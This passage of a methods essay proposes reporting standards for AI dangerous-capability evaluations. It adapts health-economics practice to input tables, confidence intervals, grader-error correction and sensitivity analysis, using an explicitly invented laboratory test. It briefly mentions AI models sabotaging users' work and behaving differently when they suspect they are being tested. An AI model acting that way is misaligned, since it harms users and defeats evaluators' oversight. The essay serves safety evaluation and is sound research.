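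For these inputs, the range has to come from the threat model. If the concern is a lone novice, evaluators might consider the tools and computing that an ordinary subscription provides. A well-funded group could afford much more. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they recommend testing across a wide range of budgets, because results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve and results at low budgets indicate what everyone else could. An evaluator who writes "16,000 to 200,000" in the table should therefore state whose resources the upper figure represents.

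### How many inputs is "every" input?

An economic model has a finite list of parameters, and its author can print all of them, though macros and other code may still hide details that matter. An AI evaluation has many more such details, and nobody could list everything that might alter an answer. The testing software has dozens of settings that most users never look at, and an evaluator who rents access to an AI model may not know how the provider has configured it. Ghosh and colleagues check whether a test is repeatable by looking for a minimum set of settings, which leaves out the hardware and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

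One alternative is to publish the code and the logs. Another evaluator can then find a default in the code that nobody thought to mention, and check the logs to see what happened in the test, including refusals that the grader mistook for wrong answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the exact code version, the provider and all relevant settings alongside the logs.

But code and logs are a poor substitute for a table. An official can read 12 rows in a few minutes but is unlikely to read 300 transcripts. The code contains the 16,000-token limit, but not the evaluator's reason for accepting it or the other limits that would have been reasonable. It also omits provider-side settings. A table can contain mistakes that only someone with the code would notice, so the two work best together, with the table for most readers and the code and logs as a supplement. Ghosh and colleagues designed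 their tool similarly, with a plain-language view and a technical view of the same record. The policy specialists they interviewed had little time to piece together technical details.

Evaluators also discard settings, and NAAIMES wants them to document what they tried, what they dropped and why. These records belong in the supplement, with the number of alternatives in the main table. If the evaluator in the example had tried eight prompts and reported only the lowest score, readers would need to know that to interpret the 54%.

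Some missing settings may make little difference. Epoch AI, in a separate analysis of AI models released between 2023 and 2025, compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with scores from its own standardised runs. Most were close, and systematic overestimation seemed rare. This is evidence against treating every undocumented default as suspicious, at least for a well-known test that outsiders can rerun. It is less relevant to the invented example, where the questions are private and the worry is that the score is too low. The results on token budgets also suggest that settings matter more in long tasks where the AI model uses tools.

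A reasonable compromise is for every evaluator to report a fixed list of inputs, including any left at a default, plus any others they have reason to think could change the conclusion. The code documents the rest. The fixed list is important because evaluators cannot always tell in advance which inputs matter, and readers notice a blank row more easily than a missing sentence.

### Inputs that should stay private

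The main objection to full reporting is that some inputs are dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators should be as open as possible by default but withhold hazardous datasets, methods of attacking an AI model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. It recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions, since developers could use even a published sample to generate similar training material. Companies may also want to protect elicitation methods that have commercial value.

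These reasons apply to only a small part of the invented table. Publishing the questions or a working method for getting round the refusal training could help an attacker or spoil the test. The time limit, number of attempts and count of refusals would be of little use to an attacker. In most rows, the evaluator can publish the value and withhold the material behind it.

Readers still need to know roughly what the questions are like, and a redacted example can show them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one for STREAM about genetically modifying a pathogen. They removed the pathogen's name and the characteristic to be enhanced but kept the four things that an answer must include. They also gave the approximate length of each passage missing from the sample answer and noted that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. This lets readers judge how demanding the test is without learning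 how to modify the pathogen. ISED suggests made-up examples for the same purpose, along with an account of how the evaluators created and checked the dataset.

Elicitation is the most contentious input. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* presents early thinking from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, on who should see which information.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
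|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | AI models tested, general methods, sample tasks, profile of human participants, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for protecting against the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

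Many of the experts consulted wanted elicitation techniques in the public tier, but too few agreed to put them there. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. In the invented table, evaluators could then publish "web search and a literature database" but perhaps not the full prompt.

The tier can also depend on the result. Some experts argue that evaluators should be more open about everything when they claim that an AI model lacks a capability, as the developer does in the example. Outsiders need to be able to check such a claim, and if it is true, the evaluator's methods should give an attacker little help. The argument is persuasive because poor elicitation is one of the most likely reasons for the claim to be wrong. But the evaluator has to decide what to publish before knowing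 whether the claim is right, and if the AI model does have the capability, a detailed account of failed attempts could save an attacker some time. When a result is above the threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

For details that stay private, McCaslin and colleagues rely on attestations from an independent party, such as a government AI institute. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer, but an attestation's value depends on its wording. Readers cannot tell from "We have seen the prompts" whether the prompts were any good. McCaslin and colleagues partly address this by asking for an attestation of how rigorous the elicitation was when rigor can only be shown through sensitive details.

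CHEERS has a similar form of restricted access, as it encourages authors to share unlocked economic models with reviewers. A reviewer can shorten the duration of benefit and see the ICER rise. Someone who attests to an AI evaluation may only read documents. To run the same kind of check, they would need the questions, code, logs and access to the AI model, so that they could change the token limit and rerun part of the test. This takes far more time and money than opening a spreadsheet. Under STREAM, a developer can also pick the party that attests, whereas a journal editor picks the reviewers.

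### A draft item

None of the existing standards for AI evaluations has an item that combines all of this. One adapted from item 22 would have to drop the exemption for studies without an economic model, deal with defaults, and prevent evaluators from leaving out a sensitive row without comment. It could read:

> An evaluation report should list in one table every input that the developer or evaluators chose, estimated or left at a default, and that could plausibly change the score or the conclusion. The table should include at least the AI model version and provider, active safeguards, prompts, tools, token and time limits, attempts per question, selection of questions, grader, treatment of refusals, human baseline and rule-out threshold. It should give each input's value, source and plausible range, and state who chose it. The most important inputs should be in the main text and the rest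 in a supplement, along with the code version. If the developer or evaluators withhold a detail, they should keep its row in the table, give the reason, and include a signed statement in which an independent party describes what it saw and what it checked.

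## How uncertain is a score, and how should a report say so?

The input table shows how the evaluator arrived at 54%, but not how different the score might have been with 60 other questions of the same kind. Evaluators can express this sampling uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

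Such an interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be drawn. A token limit that was too low would affect the answers to new questions too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that a narrower interval is no evidence that a test measures the ability people care about.

### Which questions does the interval refer to?

The "true score" depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without saying which it is. This matters because two AI models can differ clearly on the test questions even when the evidence is too weak to separate them on the wider set.

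In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. Someone worried about novices in laboratories needs to know about that wider population, since a real user will not ask the 60 test questions. At the time, AI researchers mostly put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was more than noise.

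In practice, nobody draws questions this way. Four biologists wrote the questions in the invented test, so the population is roughly the questions those biologists might have written. A novice might run into quite different problems, so evaluators should report where their questions came from as well as the interval.

### 300 answers, but only 60 questions

The width of the interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample to the next. If n answers are independent and each is either right or wrong, a score of p has

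standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. In the invented test, p is 0.54 and n is 300. The standard error is 2.9 points and the interval is 54% ± 5.6 points, or 48.4% to 59.6%. All of it is below the threshold of 60%, which seems to support the developer's conclusion that the AI model lacks the capability.

But the 300 answers are not independent. They are five answers to each of 60 questions, and an AI model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. The evaluator should first average the five answers to each question and then measure how much the 60 averages vary. If their standard deviation is s and there are m questions,

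standard error = s ÷ √m

With a standard deviation of 0.35, the same answers from the same AI model have a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval of 54% ± 8.9 points, or 45.1% to 62.9%. This interval includes the 60% threshold, so the test does not rule out a true score of 60% at the 95% confidence level.

Adding questions would reduce the margin more than adding runs. Even with unlimited runs of the same 60 questions, the margin would be about 7.6 points, because the choice of questions would still matter. With five runs per question, the evaluator would need 131 questions to bring the margin below 6 points. For benchmark accuracy on these 60 questions alone, the margin is about 4.5 points. The original margin of 5.6 points was therefore too wide for the fixed test and too narrow for the wider set of questions.

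Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same experiment. Miller's general formula handles groups of any size:

(grouped standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores from the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In results for Anthropic's AI models, the adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The standard error nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in several languages, but grew by only about 10% on another reading test.

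Miller advises against lowering the temperature setting to make the AI model answer more consistently. In one of his worked examples, with true-or-false questions, a lower temperature removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variation between questions. It can also change the average score.

### Intervals for small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often the intervals contained those scores. With 100 questions, "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did poorly.

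The rule fails when an AI model gets every question wrong, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator were certain. For 20 questions all answered wrong, the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, runs from 0% to 16%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a stated starting assumption about the true score. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method designed for groups was reliable at every test size they simulated, so the interval of 45.1% to 62.9% may be slightly too narrow.

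Researchers have also developed statistical models that separate the difficulty of the questions from the inconsistency of the answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one called HiBayES, which estimates both together. NIST applied a related technique, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The scores were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. These methods require more assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check against the data.

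NIST's analysis can also help evaluators plan their next test. AI models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably add questions to the table task and runs to the logic task.

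Whichever method evaluators use, readers need to know what variation the interval covers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) states that its intervals come from 500 resamples of its 615 questions. STREAM's example of good reporting is less clear. McCaslin and colleagues give a score of 47.3%, an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and the number of runs (ten). Elsewhere they give the same invented AI model a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between runs, it alone would produce an interval almost this wide, before accounting for the choice of questions. A developer that copied the example could understate its uncertainty and still earn full credit.

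*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist with a better rule, which requires authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the error bars, and what they assumed.

### Comparing two AI models

Developers often compare a new AI model with an earlier one, as Google DeepMind did in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should take the difference on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out. The calculation is equivalent to

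standard error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2rAB)

where A and B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions.

Suppose an earlier AI model scored 44% on the same 60 questions, also with a standard error of 4.5 points. The new model leads by 10 points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the interval for the lead is −2.5 to 22.5 points, which includes zero. With a correlation of 0.6, the paired interval is 2.1 to 17.9 points, so the improvement is distinguishable from chance. A developer that reported only the unpaired interval could describe the new model as "not significantly more capable" even though a paired analysis of the same data would show a significant improvement.

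Even a paired test can miss large differences if it has too few questions. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, evaluators need about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A similar calculation for 60 questions with five answers each gives a smallest detectable difference of about 15 points. If such a test finds no significant change, the developer should report how large a change it could have missed.

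### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far have assumed that the grades are right. In the invented test, an AI grader agreed with human experts on 90% of 60 checked answers. That rate alone doesn't show how much grading errors affect the score, because the effect depends on which answers the grader got wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that uses two rates from the human-checked answers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The corrected score is

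(raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passed 32 of the 60 checked answers and failed 28, and the experts disagreed with it on six.

| The grader's six mistakes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed six correct answers | 84% | 100% | 64% |
| Three mistakes of each kind | 91% | 89% | 54% |
| Passed six wrong answers | 100% | 82% | 44% |

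The same 90% agreement is compatible with a score well above or below the threshold. STREAM awards full credit for a summary of agreement such as a correlation, but a reader could not tell from that summary which of these rows applies. A developer should report both rates, or the four counts behind them.

Correcting the score also adds uncertainty, because 60 checked answers give only rough estimates of the two rates. For the middle row, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of roughly 40% to 69%, if the evaluator enters the 4.5-point standard error and treats the checked answers as a separate random sample. More human checking would narrow the interval. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate grader and an extremely large test, about 200 checked answers bring its total width below 10 points. They also suggest checking a small pilot sample first, then checking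 more of whichever type of answer contributes more to the uncertainty.

The correction can make a comparison much less accurate when evaluators reuse one set of human checks for several AI models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One grader's raw marks put Gemma 3 about 13 points behind. Correcting those marks with a shared set of checks widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, so error rates from one model did not apply to the other.

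Checking each model separately and using a different correction method put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points. When a grader is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. For a safety evaluation, that might mean paying experts to grade the answers.

### The people in the baseline are a sample too

The 60% threshold is the average score of 20 science undergraduates, and another 20 would have scored differently. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, the interval for their average is about 55% to 65%. The AI model scored 6 points below the students, and combining its standard error with theirs gives a margin of about 10 points either way. If the students answered the same questions as the model, a paired analysis could narrow that range.

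This extra uncertainty matters if the developer claims that the AI model is "worse than science undergraduates", but it does not arise if the developer has adopted 60% as a fixed limit. The developer needs to state which it means.

Full credit under STREAM also requires an uncertainty measure for human scores. In an invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Real baselines often come with much less information. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people. These were not safety tests, but a developer that borrows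 a human score from a published benchmark may find that nobody recorded how uncertain it was.

### Behaviour that never appeared in the test

Some safety evaluations look for behaviour that should almost never happen, such as an AI model sabotaging its user's work. Suppose evaluators run 300 independent trials and see no sabotage. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 trials. If the model did a million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases of sabotage daily. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 trials with no sabotage.

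Repeating a scenario gives less information than testing a new one. If the 300 trials were 60 scenarios run five times each, and each scenario either always or never triggers sabotage, the evaluators have only 60 independent observations and the limit is about 5%. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random.

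An average score can also hide a rare but dangerous result. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In their invented example, the AI model's best run reaches 68.8%, more than 20 points above its average, and the extra correct answers are concentrated in the two most worrying subjects. The maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts were made to interpret it.

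### From an interval to a decision

Under item 20, Husereau and colleagues warn that intervals can be misleading and difficult to estimate, and suggest that acceptability curves may be more appropriate because they are closer to the decision. Part of the difficulty is that the ICER divides extra cost by extra health. If the extra health might be close to zero, the ratio can become enormous, and a negative ICER can describe either a treatment that is cheaper and better or one that is more expensive and worse. Item 24 still calls for intervals, so authors should report them even if they also use acceptability curves.

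A test score doesn't have the problem with ratios, but its reader still has to make a decision. An official who sees "45.1% to 62.9%" knows that the threshold is inside the interval but not how likely the AI model's true score is to exceed it. An evaluator who starts with no view about the true score can calculate that probability from the same data.

| What the calculation takes into account | 95% interval | Chance that the true score is at least 60% |
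|---|---|---|
| 300 answers, treated as independent | 48.4% to 59.6% | 2% |
| Answers grouped by question | 45.1% to 62.9% | 9% |
| Grouping and grader error (three mistakes of each kind) | About 40% to 69% | 22% |

The evaluator could also plot the probability of exceeding each possible threshold, as in an acceptability curve. With answers grouped by question, lowering the threshold to 55% raises that probability from 9% to 41%. Whether 9% is low enough depends on how much harm the capability could do, and officials may disagree about that. If the evaluator reported only a mean of 54% and that it was "below the threshold", officials would not have the probability they need to debate the question.

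### A draft item

For AI evaluations, a single item could combine items 20 and 24 of CHEERS as far as they concern sampling and measurement error:

For every score that supports a conclusion, evaluators should report an interval, its confidence level, how they calculated it, and which sources of variation it covers. They should state whether the score refers only to the questions in the test or to a wider set, and describe that set. They should give the number of questions, answers per question and any other grouping, and account for these in the interval. When they compare AI models on the same questions, they should report the paired difference and its interval. If an AI model graded the answers, they should report how many answers humans checked and how often the grader passed wrong answers and failed correct ones, separately for each AI model tested. They should give the size and uncertainty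 of any human baseline. If they did not observe a dangerous behaviour, they should report the number of independent trials and the highest rate compatible with that result. If a single success could be harmful, they should report the maximum score and the number of attempts as well as the mean. If a conclusion depends on a threshold, they should also report the probability that the true score is on the other side of it, and any assumptions behind that probability.

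## How much would the conclusion change under other assumptions?

A confidence interval leaves out the effect of the evaluator's choices, such as the token limit and the marking scheme. Health economists examine choices like these with sensitivity analysis, in which they recalculate the result with other inputs or assumptions and check whether the decision changes.

### Changing one input at a time

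In a one-way analysis, the analyst starts from the main set of inputs (the "base case"), sets one input to its lowest and then its highest plausible value, and recalculates the result each time. The base case for the invented drug is an extra cost of $20,000, a gain of 0.1 in quality of life and a benefit that lasts five years, which gives $40,000 per QALY. The insurer pays up to $50,000 per QALY.

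| Input | Range | ICER at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of benefit | 2 to 8 years | $100,000 to $25,000 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.09 to 0.11 | $44,400 to $36,400 |
| Extra cost | $18,000 to $22,000 | $36,000 to $44,000 |

A tornado diagram turns each row into a horizontal bar that crosses a vertical line at $40,000. The longest bar goes at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. A second line at $50,000 shows that only the duration of benefit could change the decision. The insurer would gain little from arguing about a $2,000 difference in cost, and more from asking for a longer trial.

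An AI evaluator can do the same with the invented laboratory test. The base-case result is 54%, with 16,000 tokens per answer and no tools, and the rule-out threshold is 60%.

| Input | Lowest score | Highest score | Length of bar | Reaches 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 50% (web search only) | 63% (web search and a literature database) | 13 points | Yes |
| Token limit | 49% (4,000 per answer) | 61% (200,000 per answer) | 12 points | Yes |
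| Grader strictness | 51% (every step must be right) | 57% (minor omissions allowed) | 6 points | No |
| Refusals | 54% (all 12 counted as wrong) | 58% (all 12 counted as correct) | 4 points | No |

Web search on its own lowers the score because the AI model uses its tokens on irrelevant pages. The evaluator adds a limit of 4,000 tokens, which is below the range in the input table, to see how quickly the score falls. For refusals, 58% is the most the score could rise if the AI model would have answered all 12 questions correctly without its safeguards.

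The developer reported that the AI model lacks the capability, but that conclusion depends on a novice having no literature database and no more than a modest token limit. Changing either of these two inputs can take the score past the threshold. Changing either of the other two, the grader and the treatment of refusals, cannot overturn the conclusion alone, but a lenient grader and a generous treatment of refusals could together bring the score to about 61%.

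The diagram would not show that combination, because a one-way analysis changes only one input at a time. The joint gain could exceed 16 points, the sum of the two separate gains, if more tokens help most when the AI model has papers to read. It could also be smaller, if both changes help with the same questions. The evaluator can find out by running the test once more with both the tools and the higher limit.

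Each bar is also an estimate from only 60 questions. If the standard error is 4.5 points at both token limits and the scores have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the 7-point gain from extra tokens has a 95% interval of 1.4 to 12.6 points. Without giving such an interval, a developer should not dismiss a short bar as harmless or treat a long one as exact.

### Scenarios for structural choices

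Some assumptions have no high and low values to test. The base case for the drug assumes that patients keep the full benefit for five years and then lose it all at once. They might instead keep it for the two years of the trial and lose it steadily over the next three. The gain would then be 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 QALY, the same as from three and a half years of full benefit, so the insurer would refuse to pay.

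Analysts examine choices like this with scenario analysis, in which they rebuild part of the calculation and report the new result beside the old one. iDSI's *Uncertainty*, part of a set of standards for health economic evaluations, asks them to give the evidence for each structural assumption and to test a representative range of plausible scenarios. Husereau and colleagues reprint an example from a study of two spinal procedures. The study's analysts projected the results over 15 years because they considered the quality-of-life data too immature for a lifetime projection, then repeated the analysis for 5, 10 and 20 years.

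In an AI evaluation, the answer format is a structural choice. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well AI models solve problems in laboratory protocols. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct option. o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at this work than o1.

SecureBio recommends a harder, multiple-response format, in which the AI model has to identify every correct option. When SecureBio tested both AI models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier format allowed, which would have hidden the improvement. A reader who looked only at the score levels would find the results from the harder format more reassuring, even though those are the results that show the 9-point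 improvement.

The o3 report used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so some of the change may come from the questions rather than the format. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report, but it could have run a harder format of its own as a scenario. It did this for ProtocolQA, another laboratory test, where it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and explained the change clearly.

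To get full credit under STREAM, a developer that departs from a benchmark's recommended scoring must acknowledge and justify the departure. McCaslin and colleagues explain that different scoring methods can produce radically different results, which lets evaluators choose a favourable method. But readers needed the scores in both formats to see the gap between o3 and o1, which a justification alone would not have revealed.

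### Varying all the inputs at once

One-way and scenario analyses show what could happen but not how likely it is, so health economists also use probabilistic analysis. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution. Then they draw one value from each distribution, calculate the costs and QALYs, and repeat these two steps thousands of times. If the distributions are sound, the share of draws in which the treatment is worth its cost is the probability that the insurer would be right to fund it.

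For simplicity, suppose that only the duration of the drug's benefit is uncertain, and that it follows a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5. The ICER is $200,000 divided by the number of years, so the benefit has to last at least four years to meet a threshold of $50,000. It does in about 75% of draws. The share is about 13% at $30,000, 50% at $40,000 and 98% at $100,000. These are points on the acceptability curve, where insurers can look up their own thresholds.

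For the laboratory test, the uncertain input is elicitation. Suppose the evaluator judges that better elicitation, of the kind a novice might manage, would add 4 points to the score, with a standard deviation of 3. This is less than the largest gains in the one-way analysis, since many novices would not find the best settings. The chance that the true score is at least T is approximately

1 − Φ((T − m) ÷ s)

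where m is the expected score, s is its total standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. This normal approximation assumes that the sampling error and the gain from elicitation both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. It works well for scores near the middle of the scale. For scores close to 0% or 100%, the evaluator should simulate the result with distributions that cannot go beyond those limits.

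With sampling error alone, m is 54 and s is 4.5, so the chance that the true score is at least 60% is about 9%. With better elicitation, m is 58, s is √(4.5² + 3²) = 5.4, and the chance is about 36%.

| Threshold | Chance of reaching it, sampling error only | Chance of reaching it with better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 93% |
| 55% | 41% | 71% |
| 60% | 9% | 36% |
| 65% | 1% | 10% |
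| 70% | Less than 0.1% | 1% |

Most of the rise from 9% to 36% comes from the higher expected score. If elicitation added exactly 4 points with no uncertainty, the chance would be 33%. If it added nothing on average but had the same standard deviation of 3, the chance would be 13%. Unlike sampling error, weak elicitation pushes the score in one direction. Including the grader's errors would raise the chance from 36% to about 40%.

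The distribution, like the ranges in the input table, has to fit the threat model. If the concern were a well-funded group that would search for the best settings, the evaluator should report the highest scenario separately. Inputs may also be correlated, which iDSI asks analysts to consider. A group that can afford a large token budget probably has better tools too, so drawing the two independently would understate the chance of a very high score.

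### How far real results move

The most thorough sensitivity analyses of AI test results concern METR's time horizons. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. To estimate it, METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the expert's time to the model's chance of success.

In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizon estimates under other assumptions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the AI model with the longest time horizon, changed most because few tasks were long enough to challenge it.

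| What could differ | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent AI models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| Correction for errors in the human times | Around 30% lower for the strongest AI models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
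| Weighting of similar tasks, or leaving out the shortest tasks | Less than 10% |

The table is close to a tornado diagram, and METR concluded from it that task selection matters more than the statistics. Restricting the analysis to private tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few public tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks. The drop seems to reflect how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate when a test has few difficult ones.

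METR also found that better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on these tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The confidence interval does not show the size of this effect because it assumes that the curve has the right shape.

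Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is already very wide. Most of METR's estimates under other assumptions fall inside it, but most are also lower than the original estimate, which readers could not tell from the interval alone.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, outside statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models with a more flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better than a straight line. For some AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates were outside METR's original 95% intervals. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI models. This affects how increases in horizon should be interpreted, since moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours,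 although both are tenfold increases.

Some conclusions from these data are less sensitive to assumptions. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the long-run doubling time of horizons changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while METR's correction for errors in the human times lowered them. Claims about the pace of progress are therefore safer than claims about one AI model's horizon, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know its horizon.

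Scaffolds have had smaller effects than many people expect. In February, METR (2026) compared the simple, general scaffolds it normally uses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which critics suspected would do much better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's token budget fourfold, to 32 million, barely changed the preliminary estimate.

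*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern. Changing the scaffold moved an AI model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which could determine whether a novice can afford to use the AI model in this way. A sensitivity analysis that covers only scores would miss the difference in token use.

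Elicitation may still matter despite these results. The scaffolds in both comparisons already let the AI model use tools, whereas the hypothetical evaluator has to decide whether to allow any. AISI found that larger token budgets helped on software tasks, so METR's fourfold increase may have started from an already large budget. An evaluator needs to vary the inputs in its own test because it cannot safely use a figure from another.

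### Doubt about the test itself

All of these analyses assume that the test reasonably measures what people care about. The 36% is the chance that the AI model's true score on written questions about laboratory work is at least 60%. If such questions do not predict what a novice could do in a laboratory, the chance that the AI model would enable someone to cause harm could be much higher or lower than 36%.

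METR's time horizons come from self-contained tasks with success criteria that a computer can check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

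For its November update, METR tested AI models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. One of these tasks was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. An evaluator who tested only coding would have reached a very different view of whether AI models can do a researcher's job.

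Nguyen and Fithian propose questions for checking whether a time horizon measures the intended ability, such as whether the tasks represent real ones, whether human time means the same thing for every task, and whether human time predicts an AI model's success. The laboratory test needs similar checks. It may overstate the danger if novices fail at the practical steps, or understate it if they can describe what went wrong and ask for further advice. Varying the token limit would not show whether the test overstates or understates the danger, but an uplift study with real novices might.

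Even where no study has tested a structural assumption, evaluators can write it down and say in which direction it could move the conclusion. AI models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

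### Arbitrary ranges, costly runs and favourable choices

Critics could object that the ranges are arbitrary. An evaluator can stop at 50,000 tokens to get a reassuring result or go to a million to get an alarming one. iDSI has a related concern that probabilistic analysis can give a false impression of how uncertain the result is when there isn't good evidence for the distributions. So iDSI does not require it in every study, but analysts who leave it out have to explain why.

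Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by reporting the value at which the conclusion changes. If the score rises from 54% at 16,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, by the same amount each time the token limit doubles, it reaches 60% at about 140,000 tokens. Readers can then judge whether a novice could use that many. Evaluators can do the same for the assumed gain from elicitation. With an average gain of 2 points instead of 4, the chance of reaching the threshold is 23%, and with a gain of 6 points it is 50%. An official who would tolerate a 10% chance does not need to know which gain is right, because the chance is too high in every case.

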